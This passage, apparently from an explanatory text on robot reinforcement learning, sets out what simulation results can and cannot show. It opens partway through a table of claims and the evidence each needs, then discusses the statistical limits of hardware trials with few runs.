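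| An implementation is correct | Partly | Known returns on standard tasks; this catches large errors but can miss small ones |
| One method is better than another on robots | No | Both methods on the same hardware, with equal tuning |
| A policy rarely falls on a robot | No | Many trials on that robot |
| A test uses realistic delays and noise | No | Measurements on the robot, such as the 76-millisecond delay that Weddington and colleagues found |
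| A policy can work for hours | No | Long trials in which motors heat up |

Mehta and colleagues' LunarLander experiment is good evidence that training more on weak engines improves performance when the engine is weak. Finding out whether the method helps a robot arm required a test on the arm, where the benefit was smaller.

Hardware tests also have a weakness because they usually include few trials. MC-PILCO succeeded in all ten acrobot trials, but a controller that fails 25% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of doing so, and a 24% chance of succeeding in five out of five. Box2D can run thousands of trials in minutes, so a researcher can use it to find the perturbations that most often cause failure and reserve the few hardware trials for those the machine is likely to meet.
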